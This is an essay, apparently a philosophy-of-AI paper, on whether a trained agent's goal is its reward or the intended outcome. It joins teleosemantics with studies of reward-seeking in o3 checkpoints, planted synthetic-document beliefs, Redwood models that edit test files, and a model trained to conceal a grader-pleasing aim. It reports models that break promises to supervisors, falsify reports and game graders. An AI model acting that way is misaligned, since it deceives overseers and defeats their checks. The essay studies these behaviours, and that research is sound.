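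## The view that training history decides what a goal is about

The dependence test considers only the robot's current dispositions, not how it acquired them. Many philosophers of mind would object that this history is what makes a state about something. They hold that a thought or desire is about whatever it has the function of responding to or bringing about, and that it got this function from its past. On this view, training determined what the greenhouse robot's goal is, and its choices at the lever are at most a clue to what happened in training.

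Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantic, and they take the idea of a function from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because earlier hearts spread by pumping blood. The selection behind a function need not take generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, David Papineau and Fred Dretske both appeal to learning, and Justin Garson argues that selection can consist in keeping some things and dropping others, without copying. Garson's version suits neural networks best, because training strengthens some tendencies of a single network and weakens others.

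### From frogs to neural networks

Papineau's theory is the easiest to apply to goals because he starts from desires. He holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favor it. That effect is one that made our ancestors fitter if evolution did the selecting, or a condition that we found rewarding in the recent past if individual learning did. He then explains beliefs in terms of desires. Someone who wants food and goes to the fridge believes that there is food in it, because that is the condition under which the trip would satisfy the desire.

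Ruth Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the mechanism that uses it. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, a signal in its brain makes its tongue dart out. The tongue mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, which it could do only when there was food in front of them, so Millikan concludes that the signal means frog food. Karen Neander argues that it means something small, dark and moving, because a frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value and selection can't favor a sensitivity that no frog had.

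A few writers have applied these ideas to AI. Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, takes a thing to mean whatever some process has optimized it to reflect. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, that rates loan applicants. Nothing in its arithmetic connects the output with credit risk. They suggest that the output is about high risk because, during training, the programmers scored the network on how well its answers matched cases they had labeled "high risk". This proposal adapts Saul Kripke's account of how words refer. Cappelen and Dever use teleosemantics separately, to explain what makes the output a judgment about an applicant. They explore both theories without endorsing either.

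The historical view can explain error, which the simple causal theory struggled to do. It treats error as a kind of malfunction. If dust on the camera makes the robot take a wet plant for a dry one, its "dry plant" state has failed to do its job, much as a clogged heart does. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the explanation of error among the strengths of these theories. They also seem to need only facts about what did happen, not claims about what would happen if one connection broke and another survived. Most of the facts about an animal's history are lost, and *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* cites critics who complain that this makes the contents of thoughts unknowable. AI developers can keep a better record because they can log every reward.

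### Plants, points and dog-lookalikes

Suppose we have the robot's complete training log, and every entry records both a watered plant and a point. The training procedure responded only to the points, but because the two always occurred together, the log fits "selected for watering plants" and "selected for scoring points" equally well.

Fodor raised a parallel objection about natural selection. Some rabbits might have neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make the rabbit freeze, so that the dog is less likely to notice it. These rabbits survive more often, and the neurons spread. But a rabbit that freezes at anything that looks like a dog does just as well, so the record of births and deaths doesn't settle whether the neurons have the function of detecting dogs or of detecting anything that looks like one.

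Millikan and Neander replied that real dogs and stuffed dogs differ in what they explain. Stuffed dogs don't eat rabbits, so the rabbits with the new neurons survived because they escaped real dogs. The neurons therefore have the function of detecting real dogs.

For rabbits this is a good reply. For the robot, the same reasoning leads to the answer that its designers would least like. Of the two things that always came together in training, the point did the work. If the robot had watered a plant with a broken sensor, training would have strengthened nothing. If a short circuit had added a point while the robot stood by the window, training would have strengthened standing by the window. So the robot's goal is points, and the same goes for every robot that anyone trains with this counter, including one that never touches a lever in its life. The reply also gives up some of the theory's advantage,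 because it relies on what training would have done in cases that never arose. (In fairness, these are easy cases. Anyone who can read the training code can work them out.)

Nicholas Agar replied that "dog" doesn't quite explain the rabbits' success either. Freezing helps because the animal is a predator with certain characteristics, so the neurons should mean something like that. Similarly, he takes the frog's signal to mean small, dark, moving frog food, which combines all the properties that mattered to selection. The corresponding goal for the robot would be a watered plant that also scores a point. A robot with that goal is possible but would behave strangely. If a watered plant and a point are worth 1 to it together and nothing separately, it waters in the first of the four greenhouse trials and does nothing in the other three. None of the four robots in the table does this, and all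 of them could have come from the same training.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the objection is for animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the leading theories have ample resources to deal with it, while *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists it among the objections that nobody has yet answered satisfactorily. The objection is harder to answer for trained agents, because reward, which does the selecting in training, is also one of the two candidates for what the goal is about.

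### Whose selection counts

Neander also has a clause to deal with nearer causes, such as the light from an object. Evolution favored responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the animal's state represents the object. This asymmetry is much like Fodor's, except that it lies in the history of selection rather than in present connections.

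Neander wrote the clause for perception, but we can also use it to ask whether training favored watering as a means to points or scoring points as a means to watered plants. The training procedure favored watering as a means to points, but the designers chose that procedure, with its sensor and counter, as a means to watered plants. Demski describes a similar chain behind a language model, in which a training algorithm optimized the model, people optimized the algorithm, and evolution optimized the people. Neander's clause gives one answer for the procedure and another for the designers, and it includes no rule for choosing between them.

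Dretske's proposal doesn't help either. He considered bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down into oxygen-free mud. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that a creature represents the remote thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, since then no fixed list of nearer signs could be what it represents. A robot might well learn to recognize a wet plant by its color, its smell and the weight of the pot. But it would have learned each method because that method led to a point, so the point is still the one thing, apart from the plant, that all the methods have in common.

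One could say that the designers' intentions decide what the goal is about. Cappelen and Dever list those intentions as one possible source of an AI system's functions, alongside whatever counts as survival for the system itself and the aims of the people and the system taken together. Fodor objected to this kind of move when he rejected Dretske's learning period. A pupil learns to apply "X" to dogs, finishes the course and then meets a fox. The fox would have set off "X" during the course too, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog" unless we count what the teacher had in mind. The lever raises the same problem for the robot. The robot's case is worse because the counter would have rewarded it for using the lever during training, whereas a teacher who noticed the pupil's mistake would have corrected it.

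Fodor's naturalism ruled out any appeal to the teacher's intentions. A theory of AI goals can be less strict, since nobody doubts that designers have intentions. But if those intentions fix the robot's goal, its goal is watered plants even if it spends every day at the lever, and we can no longer ask whether training gave it the goal the designers wanted.

Cappelen and Dever face a similar choice over labels. Their programmer, Pat, wrongly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. Training could have tied the network's output either to high risk or to "high risk or one of A, B and C". Pat also invents some applicants to fill out the data, and the only basis for their labels is what Pat thinks. Cappelen and Dever would decide what the output is about by choosing the theory of content that gives the network's users the most knowledge. That may be sensible, but they are conceding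 that the training history doesn't settle the matter.

Papineau has a rule that does favor the plant. A desire for food leads to eating, then nutrient uptake, then greater fitness. He counts only the most immediate effect that isn't the work of some smaller part of the system, which excludes the nutrients. In the greenhouse, the water reaches the plant before the counter moves, so his rule would presumably exclude the point. Philosophers dispute whether the rule works in general. Even if it does, it gives the reward agent the same goal as the outcome agent, since both got their points by watering plants.

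This last problem arises whatever the details of the rule. Training usually involves some chance, and Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same data can draw slightly different distinctions among new cases. Suppose two robots have the same log, but one comes out of training as an outcome agent and the other as a reward agent. A theory that derives the goal from the log must give them the same goal. If a goal is supposed to explain what an agent does at the lever, the theory is wrong about one of them.

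### Where a desire comes from and what keeps it going

Some of the appeal of the historical view comes from confusing the claim that reward produced every disposition the robot acquired in training with the claim that those dispositions depend on reward now. If all four robots in the table learned by earning points, the first claim is true of all of them. The second is true of the reward agent, which stops watering when it no longer expects a point, but false of the outcome agent.

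Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people make this mistake when they assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. He compares reward to a chisel because it shapes how a network makes decisions, and a network can go on earning reward without representing it. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, only because this makes the next step more likely. Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a network reliably care about its reward signal, any more than they know how to make it care about human values. His argument shows that an agent can be good at earning reward without wanting it, but doesn't settle whether a particular agent is like this.

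Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an objection to Millikan, has the same structure. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously want to see red. On Millikan's theory, their brain state means that there are no snorf nearby, even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this, and Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

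Pietroski proposes planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf, which is effectively a conflict trial. The kimu would walk straight into the crowd. Their desire for red exists because it kept their ancestors safe, but it doesn't depend on safety now, so an observer would better predict where they will go by ignoring the snorf.

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes how training could produce desires of this sort. He has in mind an agent that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. He divides such a system into an agent with desires and a process that edits them, which he calls a little demon. When the agent wants something more or less than the reward warrants, the demon adjusts the desire to narrow the gap. It doesn't understand the world, so it may just adjust the agent's desire for whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. The system as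 a whole works to increase reward, but the agent inside it pursues whatever the edits have made it want. (A more reflective agent might treat reward as evidence of what is worth wanting, as de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes for natural minds.)

Byrnes calls one consequence "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward, and comes to want candy. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. By then the reward no longer surprises her, so the demon has nothing to correct, and she doesn't come to want the signals.

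When a robot notices each thing can determine what it ends up wanting, even if it waters the same plants and earns the same points. Suppose that the robot starts with no desires, that each watering earns one point, and that each edit closes half the gap between that point and the robot's total desire for what it has noticed. If it notices only the plants at first, its desire for watered plants rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and exceeds 0.999 after ten waterings. If it then notices the counter, its desires for the two can grow by less than 0.001 in total, so it is in practice an outcome agent. If it had noticed only the counter at first, it would have become a reward agent. If it had noticed both from the start, and each edit were split equally between them, it would have ended up wanting each at 0.5.

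A defender of this view can reply that the order in which a robot notices things is also part of its history. That is true, and it preserves the claim that different goals have different histories. But we know this detail matters only because we can see which desires the robot ends up with.

Byrnes thinks the reward itself will sometimes be on a trained agent's mind when an edit happens, and that the agent will then come to want reward a little. He thinks nearly all humans have a weak drive for reward alongside their other desires, which would make them more like the outcome-leaning robot than like either of the pure robots.

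### Why only present dependence counts

The difference between the two kinds of dependence affects how to run a test. Suppose an experimenter stops rewarding an outcome agent for watering but leaves the editing process on. Each unrewarded watering now halves the robot's desire for watered plants, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The effort of watering counts as 0.2 against it, so the robot waters three times and then stops. Someone who came back a week later would take it for a reward agent. But a real reward agent wouldn't have watered at all once it believed that watering earned nothing. Rewards maintain the outcome agent's desire over time, but the robot watered all three times without expecting one. The experimenter therefore has to switch learning off or count only the first few choices.

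A test of historical dependence could not tell the robots apart, because reward shaped everything that any of them learned. Rosa Cao raises a related worry about teleosemantics in general. The theory makes representation depend on how a system came to be as well as how it works now, which fits badly with how cognitive scientists work. The usual example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man that forms by accident in a swamp. On the standard historical theories, Swampman has no beliefs or desires, although the man's friends would notice no difference. The greenhouse equivalent would be a blank robot whose memory was filled, through a factory fault, with exactly the numbers found in a trained outcome agent. It would water plants that earn it no reward and leave the lever alone, but on a strictly historical view it would have no goal.

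Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, does not count such cases against his theory. He offers it as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H2O, and on Demski's summary, such a theory has to fit the actual world, not everything we can imagine. Demski sees a choice between a historical and a structural notion of optimization. In the historical sense, a thing is optimized if some process in its past optimized it. In the structural sense, it is optimized if its present structure is what one would predict if it served a purpose. The historical notion has the advantage that it doesn't attribute meaning to gas particles that briefly spell out "1+1=2", while the structural one allows that the accidental man thinks. The dependence test is closer to the structural notion, though it requires more than a structure that fits a purpose well.

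Although Cappelen and Dever are interested in history, they describe a case that favors separating the question of what a network looks for from the question of why it looks for it. A bank trains a network to approve loans and scores it on the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the network looks for in an application. "Loans that will improve the bank's health" would be an evasive answer, as it would be from a human adviser. The network looks for some unknown property, and the bank's health is the reason it looks for that property.

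Defenders of the training-history view still have one good reply, that the dependence test can't identify a goal as having gone wrong. Suppose damp gets into an outcome agent's memory and changes its weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The test implies only that the agent's goal is now points. The defender can add that the robot is broken, because the state that now drives it to the lever had the function of getting plants watered. This seems a sensible description of a damaged machine, but it assumes that training gave the state that function rather than the function of scoring points, and the training log could not establish that.

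## The view that measuring sensitivity to reward is enough

Someone responsible for a trained model may doubt that she needs to know what its goal is about. She worries that the model behaves well only because it thinks a grader rewards good behavior, and that it will behave differently once it thinks otherwise. She can test this without a theory of goals by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing how much its behavior changes.

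Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, took this approach in July 2026. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. They measure the causal sensitivity of the model's behavior to those beliefs. Their term "grader" covers whatever scores a model in training or testing and any monitor that watches it after release.

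As in Turner's argument, earning a lot of reward isn't enough to make an agent a reward-seeker. A program that learned to circle endlessly for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, instead of finishing the race, doesn't count as one. Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting. A model might think a lot about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and very little about them in casual conversation, so each measurement applies only to the kind of task it came from. The definition also doesn't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking.

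### Why not just tell the model?

The easiest way to change a model's belief is through the prompt. Højmark and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the grader prefers one coding style and somebody else prefers the opposite, then swapped the two preferences. They compared an early and a late checkpoint (copies of a model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

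Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader wherever the note appeared, but neither consistently leaned more. The early checkpoint leaned more when the note was in the instructions reserved for OpenAI or for app developers. When the note was in the user's message, the two were about level if the grader's rival was OpenAI's leadership (50 and 48 percentage points), and the late checkpoint leaned more if the rival was users (56 and 69). In five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher in two, and they tied in one.

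The most likely explanation is that models recognize the test. A prompt that sets named authorities against each other is unusual in a coding exercise. One late checkpoint wrote that perhaps it should side with OpenAI even if that lowered its grade, and then sided with OpenAI. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, raised the possibility that a remark about graders was a trap. A model that reasons this way may still be trying hard to satisfy graders. It may have inferred that the real grader is checking whether it will ignore the fake one, in which case a strong reward-seeker could look like a model that doesn't seek reward at all.

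In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call such prompts "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement. Part of their case is a little circular. They expected reward-seeking to rise during training, and they distrust the prompts partly because the prompts don't show the rise. They consider it possible, but less likely, that there was no rise. The results for GPT-5.5 are better evidence that the prompts reveal little about a lasting disposition. With the note in the user's message, the model favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. After the experimenters added a one-line label hinting at a subtle bug, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

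Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal reward-seeking more directly. In one test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number while a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned its way to an even number and answered 4. Reasoning this explicit is good evidence of reward-seeking, but its absence is poor evidence against it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to get its reward in 39–42%, so they sometimes sought reward without mentioning the grader. When they did write about being tested, they often went back and forth for so long that nobody could tell which thought had led to the action.

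### Planting a belief through documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore change a model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. Models learn much of what they know from documents, so the claim may become part of the model's background knowledge, and the later test prompt need not mention it.

The planted claims concern three choices that Python programmers make constantly: whether to build a list in a single line (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors and carry on or let the program stop at the first one. None of these choices makes code more correct, so the model has little reason to switch except that somebody wants it to.

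For each claim, the experimenters wrote a description of a world in which it is true. A language model extracted the facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news stories and academic papers, which total roughly 10 million tokens (fragments of words). In one, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotes a commitment that reflects the company's values. In another, a European aviation agency requires loops in certified software. The documents describe what somebody wants but never show an AI model complying, because a model might simply copy behavior it had read about.

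In early trials, models could state the planted facts when asked but often didn't use them while coding. The experimenters then left out two features of the standard recipe, a tag at the start of each document and a share of ordinary text, both of which had made models less likely to use the facts unless asked about them.

### Belief transfer and the opposing authority

Planting a single belief isn't enough to tell whether a model's goal is reward. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and writes more of them. Its goal may be the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility belief transfer. Similarly, if the greenhouse robot learns that the counter now gives double points for ferns, it may water them more to get the points, or because it supposes that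 the owner adjusted the counter when the ferns needed more water.

Belief transfer spoiled the team's early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Behavior shifted by about the same amount regardless of which authority a model aimed to please and which one the documents described, so the team could not infer a model's aim from the shift.

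The solution was to plant a pair of opposed beliefs in each of two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. A model that serves users can then no longer follow the grader on the assumption that users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, with the law as a control that they expect to matter least in coding. They match the two sets of documents in number, length and tone so that neither authority is promoted more strongly than the other.

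### From rates to log-odds

Let *f* be a feature such as comprehensions, and let R be the share of a copy's answers that have it. The grader gap is

gap = R(grader wants *f*, rival wants not-*f*) − R(grader wants not-*f*, rival wants *f*).

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the rival. It is zero for a model that ignores both, even one that often uses comprehensions, because the model's habits affect both copies equally.

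Percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%. A model that writes comprehensions 95% of the time can't increase its rate by more than 5 points. Højmark and colleagues therefore report most results in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R/(1 − R)) before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as about 0.4, and a rise from 89% to 99% as about 2.5. To avoid infinite values, they add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it, so a feature that never appears in 300 answers gets a rate of 1 in 302. They then average the gaps for the three coding features.

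The greenhouse example shows what a measure of sensitivity to reward captures. Suppose the robot must choose between watering ferns and watering roses, which take equal effort. In one copy of the greenhouse, the counter awards points for watering ferns and the owner wants the roses watered. In the other, the two are swapped. The robot wants to do what the owner wants with strength *a* and wants points with strength *b*. Its choices are not perfectly consistent, so the log-odds of its choosing ferns are *k* times the value of watering ferns minus the value of watering roses, where *k* measures how decisive it is. The log-odds are *k*(*b* − *a*) in the first copy and *k*(*a* − *b*) in the second. The gap between them is 2*k*(*b* − *a*).

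So the gap can grow because the robot comes to care more about points, or because it becomes more decisive. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.6 and *k* is 5, the two copies choose ferns 73% and 27% of the time, and the gap is 2. If *k* doubles, the rates become 88% and 12% and the gap doubles too, although what the robot wants hasn't changed. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, both changes make the robot more reward-seeking, since both make its behavior more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. But someone who wants to know the robot's goal would count only an increase in how much it cares about points.

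### Testing the method on models with a known aim

Nobody knows in advance what goals an ordinary model has, so Højmark and colleagues trained three models with known goals. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it tasks where the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, told it to please one of them, and kept only the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present pleasing that party as the model's own goal, and trained the model on the edited runs.

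On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and user was 81 percentage points. On three harder sets of tasks, the results for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models were also in the right direction, but the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over users.

Højmark and colleagues blame the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, and its earlier training had taught it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so the new training had to overcome both habits. When asked directly whom it aimed to please, the retrained model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time. It also favoured users more than the original model did on all four sets of tasks.

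These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the result, and another check doesn't fit them well. In fresh scenarios of the kind used in its training, the user-pleasing model sided with its target 72% of the time, against 67% and 70% for the other two. With 54 scenarios per model, these differences mean little, and they give no reason to think it had learned its aim less well. The safer conclusion is that the method tracks *changes* in a model better than it identifies whom the model favors, since a model trained with some success to please users may still have a gap of −0.5.

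The training on synthetic documents used for the measurement also clearly weakened the disposition being measured. Afterward, the three models sided with their targets in only 37–46% of the fresh scenarios, though each still favored its own target about three times as often as either of the other authorities.

### Four stages of o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethically awkward situation, such as filing a false compliance report, but the experimenters scored only the code's style.

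On average, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, and the estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for each rival. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less, though they should also have grown if training had simply made the model more obedient to any authority it had read about. The grader's increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but on one set that mixed coding with moral dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.171.

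The team also planted beliefs about honesty. In one copy, they planted the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and in the other they swapped the grader's and leadership's preferences. They then tested the model on a coding task that it can finish only with a particular editing tool. To get the access rights it needs, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

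| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 4.2 |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and the late checkpoint's odds were about 68 times as high. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

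The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already expected this. Most of the effect came from the opposite belief, which nearly stopped the promise-breaking. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whatever the grader rewarded.

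### Other explanations for the rise

Later checkpoints might just make better use of what they have read, and they do mention the planted facts more often in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference in its reasoning, and the grader gaps still grew, with probabilities of at least 0.997. This check is weaker than those probabilities suggest, because on the ten added sets of tasks it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The gaps also grew when they used percentages instead of log-odds and when they compared only answers with reasoning of similar length. They have not yet tested the grader against an authority that is just as closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide, so the late checkpoint might be responding partly to whatever sounds most like software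 engineering.

Greater decisiveness is harder to rule out. The pairs without the grader had gaps near zero, and under the robot's formula a gap of zero stays zero however large *k* becomes. So we can't tell from their flatness whether training made the model care more about the grader or made it act more consistently on a preference it already had.

Another difficulty is that the opposing belief may have little influence while the model works. On the coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints wrote almost exclusively about what the grader wanted and hardly ever about what users or leadership wanted or what European law required. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders like single quotes but never mentioned that the leadership wanted double quotes. The contrast is supposed to stop the model from inferring that everyone wants what the grader wants, but it can do this only if the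 opposing wish has some influence during the task. Otherwise, belief transfer may still occur.

Højmark and colleagues have a partial answer. Every checkpoint recalled the rival's preference at a high rate when asked directly. In the worst case of forgetting, the leadership-pleasing model named European law's preference correctly only 27% of the time, but when they trained the same model on the documents about European law alone, it was right every time. The model could therefore learn the fact, but often failed to recall it when the leadership's wishes were also involved. Ignoring everyone but the grader may also be part of seeking reward. This is plausible, but the gap then combines how much a model cares about an authority with how readily it thinks of that authority.

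### Two models trained to cheat

A further check used two models that Højmark and colleagues hadn't made. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained these models on coding tasks by rewarding them whenever their code passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems, which is an example of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading. Reward hacking doesn't have to involve reward-seeking, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests out of habit.

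In gpt-oss-120b, training in reward hacking raised the average grader gap for comprehensions on the short Python tasks from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b began seeking reward faster and more openly. The planted documents never mentioned test files, so a habit of editing test files can't explain why the models switched to the grader's preferred way of building a list. The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders.

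The weaker result for Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret. The documents concerned OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. On the promise-breaking tasks, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, partly because it almost never wrote the error-catching code that one of the three features requires.

### A model that exploited errors nobody had rewarded

An earlier experiment supports the idea that a model can learn to please graders in general. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe deliberately giving a model this aim. Reward models are programs that stand in for human judges when developers train a chatbot. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that reward models make 52 particular errors, all fictional. For instance, reward models supposedly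 give recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor.

They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, with no examples of the other five. The model began to exploit those five as well. One of them was that reward models supposedly score poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. The documents described this error, but the model had never been rewarded for writing such verses. Versions of the model that weren't trained on the documents exploited the five errors much less, so the model's beliefs about reward models evidently led it to extend the behavior to new cases.

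The model also acted on reward-model errors that it first read about in a prompt. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code, and asked a question about a different article. The model sometimes put its answer in an unnecessary code block. To check whether it would follow any group's preferences, they also tried articles about other groups, such as mathematicians, and found that it was more likely to follow those of reward models. Prompts worked here although they failed with o3, perhaps because the key fact was in an article unrelated to the question, which made it look less like a test.

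Unlike Højmark and colleagues, Marks and colleagues say what their model's objective is. They define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide range of settings, including ones it never met in training. They also draw on a distinction from the philosophy of language between wanting each of the things that reward models happen to like, such as chocolate in recipes, and wanting to do *whatever reward models like*. Only the second desire extends to an error that the model has just read about. In this respect their experiment comes closer to testing what a goal is about, because it distinguishes two goals that fit the 47 trained errors equally well.

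Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to have this aim, so their result shows that a model can have it, not that ordinary training leads to it. They also trained the model to conceal the aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a replication with its data so that others can test their own methods on it.

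### How deep do planted beliefs go?

All of this works only if documents can change what a model believes. In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny found a case where documents seemed to change a model's beliefs but didn't. Models that learn to hack their rewards often start to misbehave in other ways, such as resorting to blackmail in simulated office scenarios. A training prompt that presents the hacking as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny asked whether planting the same idea beforehand would also work.

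Jose and Stastny trained Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed reward hacking as a helpful way to find bugs. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking more favourably, argued for it in debates and rated its own hacks more leniently. They then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. However, documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning had the expected effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones.

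This challenges Højmark and colleagues only indirectly, because they looked at what models did straight after reading the documents, not at how later training changed them. It also affects some of their experiments more than others. A model is unlikely to have firm views about whether OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, so the coding preferences are mostly new associations. But in the copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time, the documents described the leadership as favoring finishing the task over honesty, which probably contradicts much of what the model had learned. If the old belief survived, both copies believed the leadership favored honesty, and only the grader's wishes differed. The gap would still be due to the grader, but the copy with the 9% rate would not have faced the intended conflict.

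Højmark and colleagues raise the related worry that more capable models may notice that a belief is artificial and hide their real preferences. They searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs of doubt and found one, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether its information about graders was a red herring. Such a search would miss doubts that a model didn't express. They also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. They say that if a new model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether the model didn't seek reward or the documents had failed.

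### What a developer would still want to know

Measuring sensitivity is enough for some purposes, because they don't require knowing what the model's goal is about. A developer can compare the gap before and after a change in training to learn whether the change makes the model more dependent on its grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap in the middle of training could also serve as a warning that the grader has begun to reward something the model believes its developers don't want.

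But the gap depends on which authorities are compared. A model might follow the grader over users and still care more about something untested, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. Models with the same gap can also have different motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on AIs that care about reward in particular misses similar motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

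Højmark and colleagues warn of more than their measurement can show. They expect a reward-seeker to be least reliable where no grader is present, because nothing then ties its behavior to what its developers intend. That would be true of the greenhouse's reward agent, which has no other reason to water plants. The reward-leaning robot, though, would follow the counter in every conflict and still water the plants after somebody took the counter away, so the warning needn't apply to it. The gap they measure shows which of two wishes is stronger, as a conflict trial does, but the warning depends on whether the agent would still have the weaker one without the stronger.

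## Which link to cut and what each cut can show

To test whether an agent would keep one of its wishes without the other, we have to cut something, and it matters what we cut. A cut in the world changes what actually brings reward. For example, if someone disconnects the sensor in the greenhouse, watering stops earning points. A cut in belief changes only what the robot believes, as when someone tells it that the sensor is dead, whether or not this is true. A cut in motive removes one of the two dispositions and leaves the robot's beliefs alone. In the simple robot, this means setting one of its weights, a or b, to zero.

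The views discussed so far call for different cuts. If training history fixes a goal, the relevant cut is in the world and in the past, because the goal depends on which behavior training would have strengthened if the sensor had been broken. A cut in belief is enough to measure sensitivity to reward. The dependence test is about motive, but experimenters usually have to settle for a cut in belief.

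### A cut that the agent doesn't notice

A planning agent acts on what it expects. If someone disconnects the sensor overnight and the robot doesn't know, the outcome agent and the reward agent will both water the plants in the morning, because both still expect a point. Their behavior therefore doesn't show which of them wants the point.

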